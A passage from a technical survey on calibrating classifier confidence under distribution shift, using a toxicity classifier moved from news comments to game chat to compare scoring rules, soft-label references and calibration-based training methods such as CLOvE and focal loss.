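where pᵢₖ is the predicted probability of class k for item i and qᵢₖ is the target. A single item can cost at most 2. The score rises from 0.25 on news comments to 0.48 on game chat, where constant answers of 0.5 would score 0.50.

With hard labels, the Brier score splits into three parts. For two classes, group the items by their predicted probability of being toxic. Let w be a group's share of all items, p its predicted probability, o the proportion of its items that are toxic, and ō the proportion of toxic items in the whole test set. Then

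Brier = 2 Σ w(p − o)² − 2 Σ w(o − ō)² + 2ō(1 − ō).

The first term, reliability, measures the mismatch between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better despite the name. The second, resolution, is large when the classifier separates comments into groups with very different proportions of toxic ones. The third, irreducible uncertainty, depends only on how common each class is, so no classifier can change it, although high resolution can offset it.

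In the example, suppose half the items in each test set are toxic, and the classifier is equally accurate on the items it labels toxic and those it labels not toxic. Uncertainty is then 0.50 in both settings. Reliability worsens from 0.001 to 0.070, and resolution drops from 0.248 to 0.089. The Brier score rises by about 0.23, of which mismatched confidence accounts for only 0.07. The other 0.16 comes from the classifier's weaker ability to tell toxic messages from harmless ones, which adjusting its confidence cannot fix.

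Log-loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) is not a proper scoring rule, because a classifier can bring it to zero by giving every prediction a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. But a change in log-loss or Brier score can come from a change in accuracy, confidence or ranking, and the score alone doesn't show which, so researchers usually report several measures together.

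### Ranking errors and unfamiliar inputs

A risk-coverage curve shows how a classifier's error rate changes as it passes its least confident cases to someone else. Coverage is the share of items it still answers, and risk is its error rate on those items. On the news comments, risk is 17% at full coverage and 7% at 60% coverage. A platform that tolerated 10% errors could leave about 68% of the comments to the classifier. On game chat, risk falls only from 31% at full coverage to 25% at 70% coverage. Since the classifier uses only two confidence levels, no threshold can reduce the risk further.

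The curve uses only the order of the confidences, so it can't show that they are all too high. It also measures both ranking and accuracy, so a classifier that makes few errors has a low curve even if it ranks its predictions at random.

When applied to errors, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence ranks them no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. In the example, AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.60. Because AUROC ignores the number of errors, extra mistakes at very low confidence would raise it while making the classifier less accurate.

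Researchers also use AUROC to test whether confidence can identify semantic out-of-distribution inputs. In this test, AUROC is the probability that a random input from a known class gets a higher confidence than a random input from outside every class. A dog-and-cat classifier that gave every dog and cat a confidence of 0.99 and every fox 0.98 would score a perfect 1, although 0.98 is far too high for an animal that is neither a dog nor a cat. Its confidence would also be useless for finding dogs it had mistaken for cats. The result depends heavily on which outside inputs are used, since foxes are harder to separate from dogs than house numbers are. The test has little meaning for a binary toxicity classifier, which rarely receives such inputs.

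In subjective tasks, a moderator may want to find the items that people dispute. A separate AUROC measures how well a classifier's uncertainty distinguishes these items from the rest. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,553 Instagram comments that five crowd workers had rated as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying. A comment was contested if no level received at least four of the five votes. The classifier's error rate was 1.9 times as high on contested comments as on the others, but its uncertainty identified contested comments with an AUROC of only 0.54. Calibrating the classifier against the workers' votes left this figure near chance. A classifier's confidence may therefore help to find its errors without helping much to find the comments that people dispute.

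### What rescaling can repair

Temperature scaling can fix most of the calibration error on game chat, provided that someone labels enough messages to fit it. A temperature of 2.68 lowers the confidence of 0.95 to 0.75 and the confidence of 0.70 to 0.58:

| Measure | News comments | Game chat | Game chat, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% | 69% | 69% |
| Average confidence | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.70 |
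| ECE | 0.02 | 0.185 | 0.01 |
| Log-loss | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| AUROC for errors | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

ECE is now better than it was on the original data, but the classifier makes the same 310 mistakes. A paper that reported only ECE could present this as a complete recovery from the shift.

Without labels from game chat, the practitioner would have to fit the temperature on news comments. The classifier is only slightly overconfident on those, so the best temperature is about 1.13. Using it on game chat reduces ECE from 0.185 to about 0.17.

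### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a classifier is calibrated on a set of inputs, its average confidence equals its accuracy on them. Practitioners would like to use this to estimate accuracy in new settings, where they often have many inputs but no labels. On game chat, however, this estimate would be 87.5%, while the true accuracy is 69%.

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) finds average confidence unreliable and instead uses the difference of confidences, which is how far average confidence drops from the original data to the new data. The method treats this drop as a sign of lost accuracy. Overconfidence that is the same on both datasets cancels out. In the example, confidence rises by 0.025, so the simplest version of the method would raise the accuracy estimate from 83% to 85.5%.

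Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence, a method for estimating a classifier's error rate on new data. It uses labelled data from the original distribution to find a threshold t such that the share of items with confidence below t equals the error rate. The share of new items with confidence below t is then the estimated error rate on the new data. The threshold can also apply to the entropy of the output instead of its confidence. The estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across image and text datasets.

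The method would still fail on game chat. The error rate on news comments is 17%, so the threshold has to cut off 170 of the 400 low-confidence comments. If it cuts off the same proportion of the 300 low-confidence messages in game chat, the estimated accuracy is about 87%. All three methods go wrong because game chat produces more high-confidence predictions than news comments and so looks easier.

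Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data under every shift. Even someone who knew the original distribution and the distribution of the new inputs perfectly could identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if assumptions about the shift determined how the new inputs are labelled. In their example, inputs come from two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, and the proportions of the two curves change. Either one class has become more common, or the inputs have changed while the labelling rule has stayed the same. Both explanations fit the unlabelled data, but they imply different error rates.

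In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, which is 1 when the method ranks the models correctly. Thresholded confidence had a correlation of 0.95 on photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise. On CivilComments, a set of online comments with toxicity labels and a demographic shift, its correlation was 0.81, and that of the difference of confidences was −0.10.

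Most methods failed when the test data consisted of a subgroup that broke a correlation in the training data. Thresholded confidence had a correlation of 0.39 on blond men in a set of celebrity photographs and 0.05 on chest X-rays of ill women. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence caused the failure on blond men. Most blond people in the training photographs were women, so the models classified blond men as not blond with high confidence. When the researchers tested the methods on subgroups without such a correlation, the failures disappeared. This fits the earlier account of shortcuts, which can produce wrong answers without lowering confidence.

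Yu and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether these estimates need calibration. Thresholded confidence worked better on models pretrained without class labels, which they think may be because such models are less overconfident, though they did not test this directly. Another method, called Agreement, estimates accuracy from how often different models give the same answer. The theory behind it assumes that the models are calibrated as a group. Yet the rank correlation between its estimates and actual accuracy was higher on microscope images from new experimental batches (0.98) than on artistic renderings of objects (0.93), even though calibration was much worse on the microscope images. Yu and colleagues conclude that Agreement does not necessarily rely on calibration. However, rank correlation is a lenient test, because a method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would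 still rank the models correctly.

### Which answer counts as correct

All the scores above need a correct answer to compare with the prediction. Suppose people divide 62%, 25% and 13% over three classes. One model outputs exactly these shares, and another outputs 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01:

| Output | Brier score against the majority label | Brier score against the people's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62, 0.25, 0.13 | 0.224 | 0 |
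| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.202 |

Both models predict the same class, so they have the same accuracy, but the choice of reference reverses their ranking. It can also affect which kind of training looks best, since in some experiments training on hard labels gives better ECE but worse results on distribution-based measures than training on soft labels.

Baan and colleagues argued in 2022 that the majority label is the wrong reference when people inherently disagree. They reasoned that any sensible measure should treat a classifier as perfectly calibrated if it outputs the human label distribution for every item. ECE against the majority label fails this requirement, because it gave the oracle an ECE of 0.25. A classifier could reach an ECE of zero only by moving its probabilities away from the human distribution.

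They proposed three measures that compare the output with the votes item by item, which also removes the need for bins:

- The distribution error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the vote shares.
- The entropy error is the entropy of the output minus the entropy of the votes. It is negative when the model is more certain than the people.
- The ranking score is the share of items on which the model puts all the classes in the same order as the people do.

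To test whether lowering ECE brings a model's predictions closer to people's votes, they applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, the fine-tuned language model they had compared with the oracle. They chose the temperature on the test set to give the method its best chance. ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distribution error fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Temperature scaling produced fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that matched the votes almost exactly. A single temperature has to work for both the sentence pairs that people agree on and those they disagree on.

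The average entropy error rose from −0.26 to 0.12, so the rescaled model was more uncertain than the people. This makes sense if its probabilities have to account for both human disagreement and the model's own errors. The model disagreed with the majority on 26% of the pairs, so its confidence has to be lower than human disagreement alone would justify.

Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, keeps the bins but changes the reference. For two classes, ordinary ECE can compare the average predicted probability of toxic in each bin with the proportion of items labelled toxic. The soft version compares it with the average soft label:

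SMECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · |p̄ₘ − q̄ₘ|

where p̄ₘ is the average predicted probability in bin m and q̄ₘ the average soft label. If every label is 0 or 1, the formula gives ordinary ECE.

Suppose 60% of raters would call each of 100 comments toxic, and the classifier gives each one a probability of 0.6. The gap is 0.4 with majority labels from a large crowd, which count all 100 comments as toxic, and 0 with soft labels. Leznik simulated a similar case in which labels came from a cut-off at a probability of 0.5. A model that output the true probabilities had a SMECE of exactly 0 but an ECE of 0.115, with either 500 or 10,000 test items. A model with logits three times too large had an ECE of about 0.04, so it looked better by ECE than the correct model.

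The lasting error comes from the cut-off, and ordinary ECE would work if each label came from one randomly chosen rater. About 60 of the 100 comments would then be labelled toxic, and the gap would shrink towards zero as the number of comments grew, as Leznik acknowledges. SMECE also still lets errors cancel out. If 90% of raters call each comment toxic in one half of the data and 30% do in the other half, a constant probability of 0.6 gives a SMECE of 0, though it is wrong by 0.3 on every comment. The item-by-item measures would detect these errors, but they need enough votes on each comment to estimate the share of raters who chose each label.

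The Brier score against vote shares is also an item-by-item measure, and several recent studies rely on it. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), for example, combines it with a version of ECE that uses the human distribution. When each item has only a few votes, the average score has a floor above zero. A classifier that predicted a true 60/40 split exactly would still average a Brier score of 0.096 against the shares from five votes. Bisharat and colleagues estimate the corresponding floor for their cyberbullying data at 0.069.

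### Fitting a temperature to people's votes

The choice of reference also affects post-hoc calibration, because the practitioner has to decide which labels to fit. Dogah, whose hard-label temperatures were always the lower ones, also compared Brier scores measured against human votes. The hard-label temperature gave the worse score in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 0.079 for language and 0.003 for images. Isotonic regression, a more flexible calibration method that fits a rising step function to the probabilities, also left a gap in Brier score in every case.

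The design almost guarantees a gap in this direction. Dogah chose the human-label temperature to minimise the Brier score, fitting it on half of the contested items, and then tested it with the same score on the other half. The hard-label temperature came from different, more ordinary items and a different loss. The results suggest that this mattered, because the hard-label temperature fitted the contested items poorly even when judged against hard labels. In five of the six language cases, the temperature fitted to human votes also gave the lower ECE against the majority labels. For one model, ECE fell from 0.241 to 0.041.

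The models' low accuracy also limits the results. On one of the two language datasets, all three models were right on only 50–53% of the items, and on the other the largest model was right on 53%. Dogah calls the results on the first dataset near chance, although random guessing among three classes would give 33%. A model that is wrong half the time needs a high temperature whether or not people disagree, so part of the gap probably reflects the models' own errors. The two largest gaps, 0.134 and 0.119, come from models in this accuracy range. Dogah also expected the gap to grow with model size, and treats the first dataset as inconclusive on that question because all three models had low accuracy on it.

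Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, ran a cleaner comparison. They fitted both temperatures on the same items with the same type of loss and changed only the labels. They then computed ECE against labels drawn at random from the human votes, averaged over 100 draws. Each dataset had two models:

| Dataset and model | ECE, majority-label temperature | ECE, human-vote temperature | Gap in Brier score |
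|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 1.5% | 0.002 |
| Small photographs, ViT-B/16 | 4.5% | 0.9% | 0.004 |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa-Large | 10.6% | 3.2% | 0.017 |
| Sentence pairs, DeBERTa-v3 | 11.6% | 3.5% | 0.020 |

Human votes gave better results throughout, which supports the direction of Dogah's finding, but the Brier gaps for language are about a quarter of Dogah's average. The comparison is rough because the models differ between the studies, but it suggests that much of Dogah's larger gap came from fitting the temperatures on different items.

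Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to hard labels, which favour confident predictions and so affect the fitted temperature. On items where the model gives the majority class more probability than its vote share, majority labels push the temperature down and vote shares push it up. In an artificial dataset with one ambiguous cluster, fitting to majority labels gave a temperature of 0.62, which made the model more confident. ECE against the majority labels improved from 3.3% to 1.1%, but ECE against the underlying label distribution worsened from 6.3% to 9.6%.

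More flexible calibrators did not solve the problem when they were fitted to majority labels. Tao and colleagues tested two of them on RoBERTa-Large with the sentence pairs. The first predicts a separate temperature for each item from its logits, and the model's ECE was 11.4%. The second transforms all the logits together, and the ECE was 11.6%, compared with 2.6% when the same method was fitted to human votes.

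Calibrating to human votes can work with only one vote per item. Tao and colleagues got nearly the same temperatures from one randomly chosen vote per item as from the full distributions. A temperature is a single number fitted to the whole dataset, so the noise in individual votes averages out. Bisharat and colleagues found that a calibration map with 12 parameters did about as well with one vote per comment as with five. The data does need to keep individual votes instead of replacing them with the majority vote.

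Bisharat and colleagues' classifier had a Brier score of 0.294 against the workers' votes. Fitting a temperature to majority labels reduced it to 0.182, and fitting a richer map to the same labels reduced it to 0.164. Fitting such a map to the vote shares instead gave 0.144. Most of the improvement came from removing plain overconfidence. The vote shares contributed about 0.02, similar in size to the language gaps Tao and colleagues reported. On two other datasets, about irony and abuse, the map fitted to vote shares was no better than a temperature fitted to majority labels.

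### When the majority label is the right reference

The vote shares can be the wrong target when a platform has to decide whether to delete a comment. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of a predicted probability: how likely the model is to be right, and what share of people would choose a label. A probability of 0.6 for toxic could come from a classifier that can't interpret the comment well, or from one that can and predicts that 60% of people would call it toxic.

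The right confidence depends on how the platform makes its decision as well as on what people think. If the platform follows the majority of a large panel, a classifier that is certain people split 60/40 on a comment should be almost certain of the decision. A confidence of 0.6 would send the comment to a moderator unnecessarily. With a panel of five, the decision is uncertain, because a different five raters might well reach the opposite verdict.

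Some labelling projects also aim for a single answer per case from the start. Their guidelines prescribe how annotators should judge each case, as a written moderation policy might, and the projects treat any remaining disagreement as error. The 2024 paper accepts that training a model to match its confidence to its accuracy is safer with such labels.

Bisharat and colleagues tested whether knowing how much people disagree about a comment helps decide which comments to send to a moderator. When the classifier sent the 30% of comments with the lowest confidence, it was right on 77.0% of the rest. Combining confidence with the actual disagreement among the five workers raised this only to 77.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. When half the comments were sent, the combined ranking reached 82.8%, against 79.7% for confidence alone, but it also removed the comments whose majority labels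 were least reliable, which made the remaining ones easier to get right. All these figures treat the majority label as correct, so they support routing by confidence only for platforms that do the same.

They recommend using confidence to choose which comments a moderator reviews, and showing the moderator the predicted vote shares for each one. Nobody has yet tested whether seeing the shares helps moderators make better decisions. The 2024 paper goes further and recommends two outputs, with the predicted distribution representing people's views and another model estimating the chance of error. That would avoid using one number for both, but would require building and checking a second model.

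## The view that calibration training makes classifiers more robust

This view is best supported when the training data come from several domains, meaning separate sources such as hospitals, countries or websites. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a classifier calibrated in each training domain separately cannot depend on features whose relationship to the label changes between domains. The paper's methods also raised accuracy on new data. Most calibration losses, however, use a single domain, and under shift they mainly reduce overconfidence and leave accuracy roughly unchanged.

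### Calibration in every domain

Let f(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to class 1, and let Y be 1 for that class and 0 for the other. Wald and colleagues require

E[Y | f(X) = α, domain e] = α

for every training domain e and every value α that the classifier outputs there. Suppose a classifier gives some patients a 0.9 probability of being ill, and 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. On the pooled data, the classifier may look perfectly calibrated. But the features that led to the 0.9 mean something different in each hospital, and may mean something else again in a third.

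A classifier that meets this condition is invariant across the training domains: a given output implies the same chance of class 1 in all of them. The proof takes one line. If the classifier outputs α in domains 1 and 2, then

E[Y | f(X) = α, domain 1] = α = E[Y | f(X) = α, domain 2].

Conversely, any invariant classifier can be calibrated in every domain by replacing each output α with g(α), the average of Y among inputs with that output. Invariance makes g(α) the same in every domain. The replacement doesn't raise squared error in any domain, because the average of Y is the constant prediction with the lowest squared error on those inputs.

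The coloured digits from *Invariant Risk Minimization* show how the condition penalises an unreliable feature. Let domain A be the training set in which colour agrees with the label 80% of the time, and domain B the one in which it does so 90% of the time. If the classes are equally common and shape and colour err independently, the correct probabilities of class 1 are:

| What the classifier uses | Domain A | Domain B |
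|---|---|---|
| Colour, which indicates class 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Shape and colour, which both indicate class 1 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Shape, which indicates class 1, and colour, which indicates class 0 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Shape, which indicates class 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The colour-only classifier with a confidence of 0.85 is calibrated on the pooled data but off by 0.05 in each domain. A classifier that uses only shape can output 0.75 and be calibrated in both domains. Among classifiers that treat the two classes symmetrically, the only other one calibrated in both domains gives every digit a probability of 0.5. The calibration condition therefore has to be combined with some requirement on accuracy.

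With more features, it takes more domains to rule out the unreliable ones. Wald and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers with Gaussian features. Suppose the classes are equally common, and in domain i the logit averages mᵢ for class 1 and −mᵢ for class 0, with variance vᵢ for both. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of class 1 at a logit of s are 2mᵢs/vᵢ, so a given logit implies the same probability in every domain only if mᵢ/vᵢ is the same in all of them. A spurious feature, whose relation to the label varies by domain, generally changes this ratio unless its weight is zero. Its effects might cancel out in two domains, but each further domain adds another equation that the weights must satisfy. With d spurious features, more than 2d domains force all their weights to zero, except in cases that have probability zero. For 100 spurious features, this guarantee requires at least 201 domains.

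### Results on digits and real data

Wald and colleagues turned the condition into three methods. The simplest selects among finished models: of those above a minimum validation accuracy, it takes the one with the lowest ECE averaged over the training domains. Robust isotonic regression recalibrates a finished model with the rising function that minimises squared error in the worst domain. The most ambitious method, CLOvE, adds a penalty to the training loss for each domain:

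(1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢ − pᵢ)(cⱼ − pⱼ) k(pᵢ, pⱼ)

where m is the number of examples, pᵢ is the confidence of prediction i, and cᵢ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weight k is largest when two confidences are equal. If predictions with similar confidence are wrong too often, most of the large differences cᵢ − pᵢ are negative, their products are positive and the penalty rises. If the predictions are right as often as their confidence implies, the differences cancel out. For a single domain, this penalty is an earlier calibration loss called maximum mean calibration error, or MMCE.

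One experiment used 300 models trained with different methods and settings on Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured digits. Average expected calibration error (ECE) in the training domains had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the test domain. The model with the best validation accuracy scored 85.4% in the training domains and 11.0% in the test domain. Choosing the model with the lowest ECE among those that met a minimum validation accuracy gave 65.0% test accuracy, but only when the minimum was below 75%. With a higher minimum, test accuracy dropped sharply. The best possible accuracy from digit shape is known to be 75% in this task, but a practitioner with real data wouldn't know where to set the minimum.

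They also used four datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of distribution shifts from real applications. Pooled recalibration here means ordinary isotonic regression, which ignores the domains:

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Pooled recalibration | Robust recalibration | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW: land use in satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
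| Camelyon17: tumours in tissue images, accuracy at a new hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| CivilComments: toxicity, average accuracy over demographic groups | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |
| PovertyMap: wealth from satellite images, correlation with true values | 0.832 | 0.827 | 0.834 | not applied |

These are gains in accuracy, which few other calibration methods have produced under shift. CLOvE also improved models already trained with other robustness methods. The FMoW gain is large compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was less than 2 points. But on Camelyon17 the standard deviation for ordinary training was 14 points, and the PovertyMap difference is negligible.

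Calibrating each domain separately doesn't explain all of the gain. On CivilComments, pooled recalibration accounted for 13.3 of the 16.7 points. In a two-class task, recalibrating with an increasing function changes accuracy only by moving the cut-off between the classes, so this part of the gain cannot come from dropping spurious features. The CivilComments test also covers mentions of the same eight demographic identities as the training data, so it contains no new domain.

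CLOvE also had the advantage of retraining the top layers on labelled validation data that the original model had not learned from. The main results include no model retrained on those data without the penalty, so some of CLOvE's gain may come from the extra labels. Wald and colleagues changed the standard data splits to obtain several validation domains, so their figures aren't directly comparable with other WILDS results.

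### Calibration on overlapping groups

Multicalibration extends the idea from separate domains to many groups that can overlap, such as long comments, comments about religion and comments by new users. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, write it as

E[(Y − f(X)) · h(X) | f(X)] = 0, for every function h in a set H.

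If h is 1 for members of a group and 0 otherwise, the equation requires calibration on that group. But h can also assign weights, and the right weights make the training data resemble a new domain. Suppose 10% of the training comments are long, but 50% of the comments on a new site are. Weighting each long comment by 5 and each short one by 0.56 reproduces the new mix. A classifier that is calibrated on long and short comments separately is therefore calibrated on the new site too, if nothing else has changed.

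The weight is the ratio of an input's probability in the new domain to its probability in training. If H contains this ratio, calibration carries over to the new domain under covariate shift. Wu and colleagues prove that if H is rich enough, the squared error in the new domain is also close to the lowest achievable.

Multicalibration can also cover changes in the relation between inputs and labels if h depends on both x and y. If H contains the corresponding ratio for every training domain, multicalibration on the pooled data is equivalent to invariance across the domains. Since the condition is linear in h, it also covers any new domain whose ratio is a weighted sum of those in H, such as a new mixture of the training domains. The guarantee is weaker than under covariate shift. In a covered domain, adjusting the classifier's outputs can't reduce its squared error, but a classifier that uses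 different features might do much better.

H can also be too large. If H includes h(x, y) = y, a calibrated classifier must predict every label exactly, which is impossible when labels are noisy. In general, a larger H protects against more shifts but may force the classifier to give up useful features.

Wu and colleagues tested an algorithm based on this theory on predicting numbers instead of classes. When the occupations in an income dataset changed, the algorithm's root-mean-square error was 0.428, compared with 0.487 for ordinary training and 0.455 for CLOvE. A model trained on data from the target occupations reached 0.332, so most of the gap between it and ordinary training remained.

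On PovertyMap, the researchers measured the correlation in urban and rural areas and took the lower of the two. It was 0.48 for ordinary training, 0.46 for CLOvE and 0.50 for the new algorithm, but these differences are well within the margins of error. CLOvE reached 0.51 when they chose its settings using data from new countries. They attribute this sensitivity to the choice of settings to the weight on CLOvE's calibration penalty, because the best weight depends on the shift.

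### Calibration losses for a single domain

Most training sets aren't divided into domains, and most calibration losses don't need them to be. Focal loss, for example, changes the cross-entropy loss on a hard label from −log p to

−(1 − p)^γ log p

where p is the probability of the labelled class and γ is often 3. At p = 0.2, its gradient is 13% larger than that of cross-entropy, but at p = 0.9 it is only 0.4% as large. The push towards certainty nearly stops once the network is fairly confident, which also limits the growth of the weights. The minimum is still at p = 1, however, so focal loss slows the growth of the logits without setting a limit.

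Focal loss can make a network underconfident on disputed items even if it learns perfectly. With γ = 3, if the target is 0.6, or if 60% of otherwise identical comments are labeled toxic, the loss is lowest at a predicted probability of about 0.53.

On ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs, Mukhoti and colleagues reduced the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet from 17.5% to 4.5% with a version of focal loss that varies γ. Temperature scaling alone achieved 3.4%, and combining the two achieved 2.0%.

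"Calibrating Deep Neural Networks Using Focal Loss" reports a gain in detecting shifted inputs. It tests whether output entropy separates CIFAR-10 test images from house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. Focal loss with γ = 3 raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.97 for one network, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 for another. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the version with a variable γ raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85 for one network and from 0.81 to 0.87 for the other. A noisy photograph of a dog still belongs to the dog class, so this second result shows only that noise made the networks less certain. It doesn't show that their uncertainty distinguished the noisy images they misclassified from those they classified correctly. Label smoothing lowered AUROC in three of these four tests.

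Entropy regularisation discourages confident outputs directly. It subtracts βH(p) from the cross-entropy, where H(p) is the entropy of the output and β sets the strength. For two classes and a hard label, the loss is lowest where

β · z · σ(z) = 1,

with z the gap between the logits. At β = 0.1, the value that worked best for Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, the solution is a gap of about 10 and a confidence of 0.99995. This limit is finite but very high, whereas label smoothing with ε = 0.1 has its minimum at a gap of 2.9. Entropy regularisation improved calibration in their experiments on ordinary test images, which is a gain in confidence on familiar data and doesn't establish one under shift.

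Mixup, the main subject of their paper, trains the network on blends of randomly chosen pairs of examples:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. An image that is 70% dog and 30% cat gets the target (0.7, 0.3). Averaging two sentences makes no sense, so for text they blend the vectors that represent the words. Mixup generally improved calibration more than label smoothing or entropy regularisation did, though blending too strongly made networks underconfident.

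Thulasidasan and colleagues also tried blending the images while giving each blend the hard label of the nearer class. This did not improve calibration as much, so the softer targets contribute something beyond extra variety in the training data. Networks trained with mixup were less overconfident on out-of-distribution inputs and random noise, but the accuracy gain, about 0.4 points on the ImageNet photo collection, was on ordinary test images. Unlike training on annotators' votes, mixup carries no information about which items people dispute, because the blending ratio is random.

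Other losses target calibration error itself. Ordinary ECE is a poor training loss because a small change in confidence usually leaves a prediction in the same bin, which gives gradient descent little to work with. Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, let each prediction belong partly to every bin. A prediction with confidence c belongs to bin j in proportion to

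exp(−(c − ξⱼ)²/T)

where ξⱼ is the centre of the bin and T controls how gradually membership falls off. The resulting soft ECE changes smoothly, so they can add it to the usual loss. They also developed a loss called S-AvUC, which penalises predictions that are right but uncertain or wrong but certain.

On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, focal loss combined with S-AvUC gave a calibration error of 1.6%, compared with 9.1% for cross-entropy and 5.4% for cross-entropy with temperature scaling. Accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.1%. Under shift, calibration losses again gave lower calibration error than cross-entropy with temperature scaling, but error rates changed little.

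Which loss worked best depended on the data. On corrupted CIFAR images, focal loss and MMCE did better than the new losses, although they had done worse on clean images. S-AvUC did best on shifted versions of ImageNet, but large errors remained. On artistic renderings of ImageNet objects, all four losses tested had a calibration error of roughly 22–24% and misclassified more than three quarters of the images.

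### Better features before calibration

Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, observe that calibration losses often shrink the difference in confidence between right and wrong predictions. Their method, RefCal, therefore trains a network in two stages. The first uses supervised contrastive learning, which moves features from the same class closer together and features from different classes further apart. The second freezes the features and trains a linear classifier on them with a calibration loss.

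They tested it on CIFAR-100 images with five levels of added noise. These are averages over the five levels:

| Loss | Accuracy, loss alone | Accuracy, RefCal | ECE, loss alone | ECE, RefCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 24.8% | 33.0% | 24.7% | 16.9% |
| Cross-entropy with temperature scaling | 24.8% | 33.0% | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| Label smoothing | 23.5% | 30.0% | 3.4% | 14.9% |
| MMCE | 23.5% | 32.2% | 24.9% | 2.0% |
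| AdaFocal, an adaptive focal loss | 34.8% | 32.4% | 37.9% | 7.8% |

RefCal usually improved both accuracy and calibration, but the table gives little evidence that calibration training raises accuracy. Accuracy with RefCal was 30–34% for every loss tested, including plain cross-entropy, so the contrastive stage probably accounts for most of the gain. Label smoothing and MMCE alone gave slightly lower accuracy than cross-entropy. AdaFocal raised accuracy by 10 points but raised ECE by 13. Label smoothing was well calibrated alone but much worse calibrated with RefCal.

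It is less clear whether RefCal improves the ranking of doubtful cases. With cross-entropy, a ranking score rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on the noisy images, but Hebbalaguppe and colleagues describe this score in one place as separating right predictions from wrong ones and in another as separating the classes. They also tested how well a CIFAR-10 network detects house numbers. AUROC rose from 0.959 to 0.975 with cross-entropy but fell from 0.983 to 0.973 with MMCE.

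### When calibration does not carry over

Calibration on one domain does not guarantee calibration on another. In the earlier example of "kill", a calibration loss computed only on news comments would not penalise the classifier for relying on the word. At best, the loss would lower the classifier's confidence in general, so its mistakes in game chat would do less harm.

A developer with labelled comments from both sites could detect the problem, because the same output would be right on one site and wrong on the other. But the developer could also use those labels to train on game chat directly. The theory of Wald and colleagues is most useful for a third site, and only if that site differs from the first two in ways similar to how they differ from each other. If "trash" is an insult on both training sites but a harmless term on the third, calibrating on the first two won't prevent the classifier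 from misjudging it on the third.

The proof for linear classifiers also assumes that class frequencies are the same in every domain. If they differ, even a reliable feature can fail the condition. In the earlier example, the correct toxicity probability fell from 0.88 on balanced data to 0.28 on a site where 5% of comments were toxic. A penalty for miscalibration in each domain could then make the classifier rely less on reliable features.

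Subjective tasks create a further difficulty, because Wald and colleagues assume that the domain does not directly affect the label. If each pool of annotators counts as a domain, this assumption fails whenever the pools judge the same comments differently. If one pool labels every kind of comment toxic more often than another does, no classifier that uses only the text can be calibrated for both, and the classifier is penalized for a real difference of opinion between annotators.

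Large networks raise another problem, which Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) demonstrate in *Malign Overfitting* using a simple linear setting with two training domains. Each input combines a core signal that always has the same relation to the label, a spurious signal that varies by domain, and noise in far more dimensions than there are training examples. They prove that for some problems of this kind, any learning method that separates all the training examples by a margin will, with 99% probability, produce a classifier with an error rate of at least 50% in some possible domain. A classifier that separates the examples using only the core signal exists, but no method can reliably identify it from the data. A method that tolerates training errors can find a nearly invariant classifier in the same setting.

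In that setting, calibration on several subsets requires ignoring the spurious signal, so classifiers that fit the training data perfectly fail this test too. They can still look calibrated during training. A network that labels every training example correctly with confidence near 1 is calibrated on those examples in every domain, so a penalty such as CLOvE's falls almost to zero whatever features the network uses. Karandikar and colleagues had the same problem with a single domain and changed their training procedure to address it. Computing the penalty on data the network has not yet learned from, as Wald and colleagues did on WILDS, also helps, but only until the retrained layers memorise that data too.

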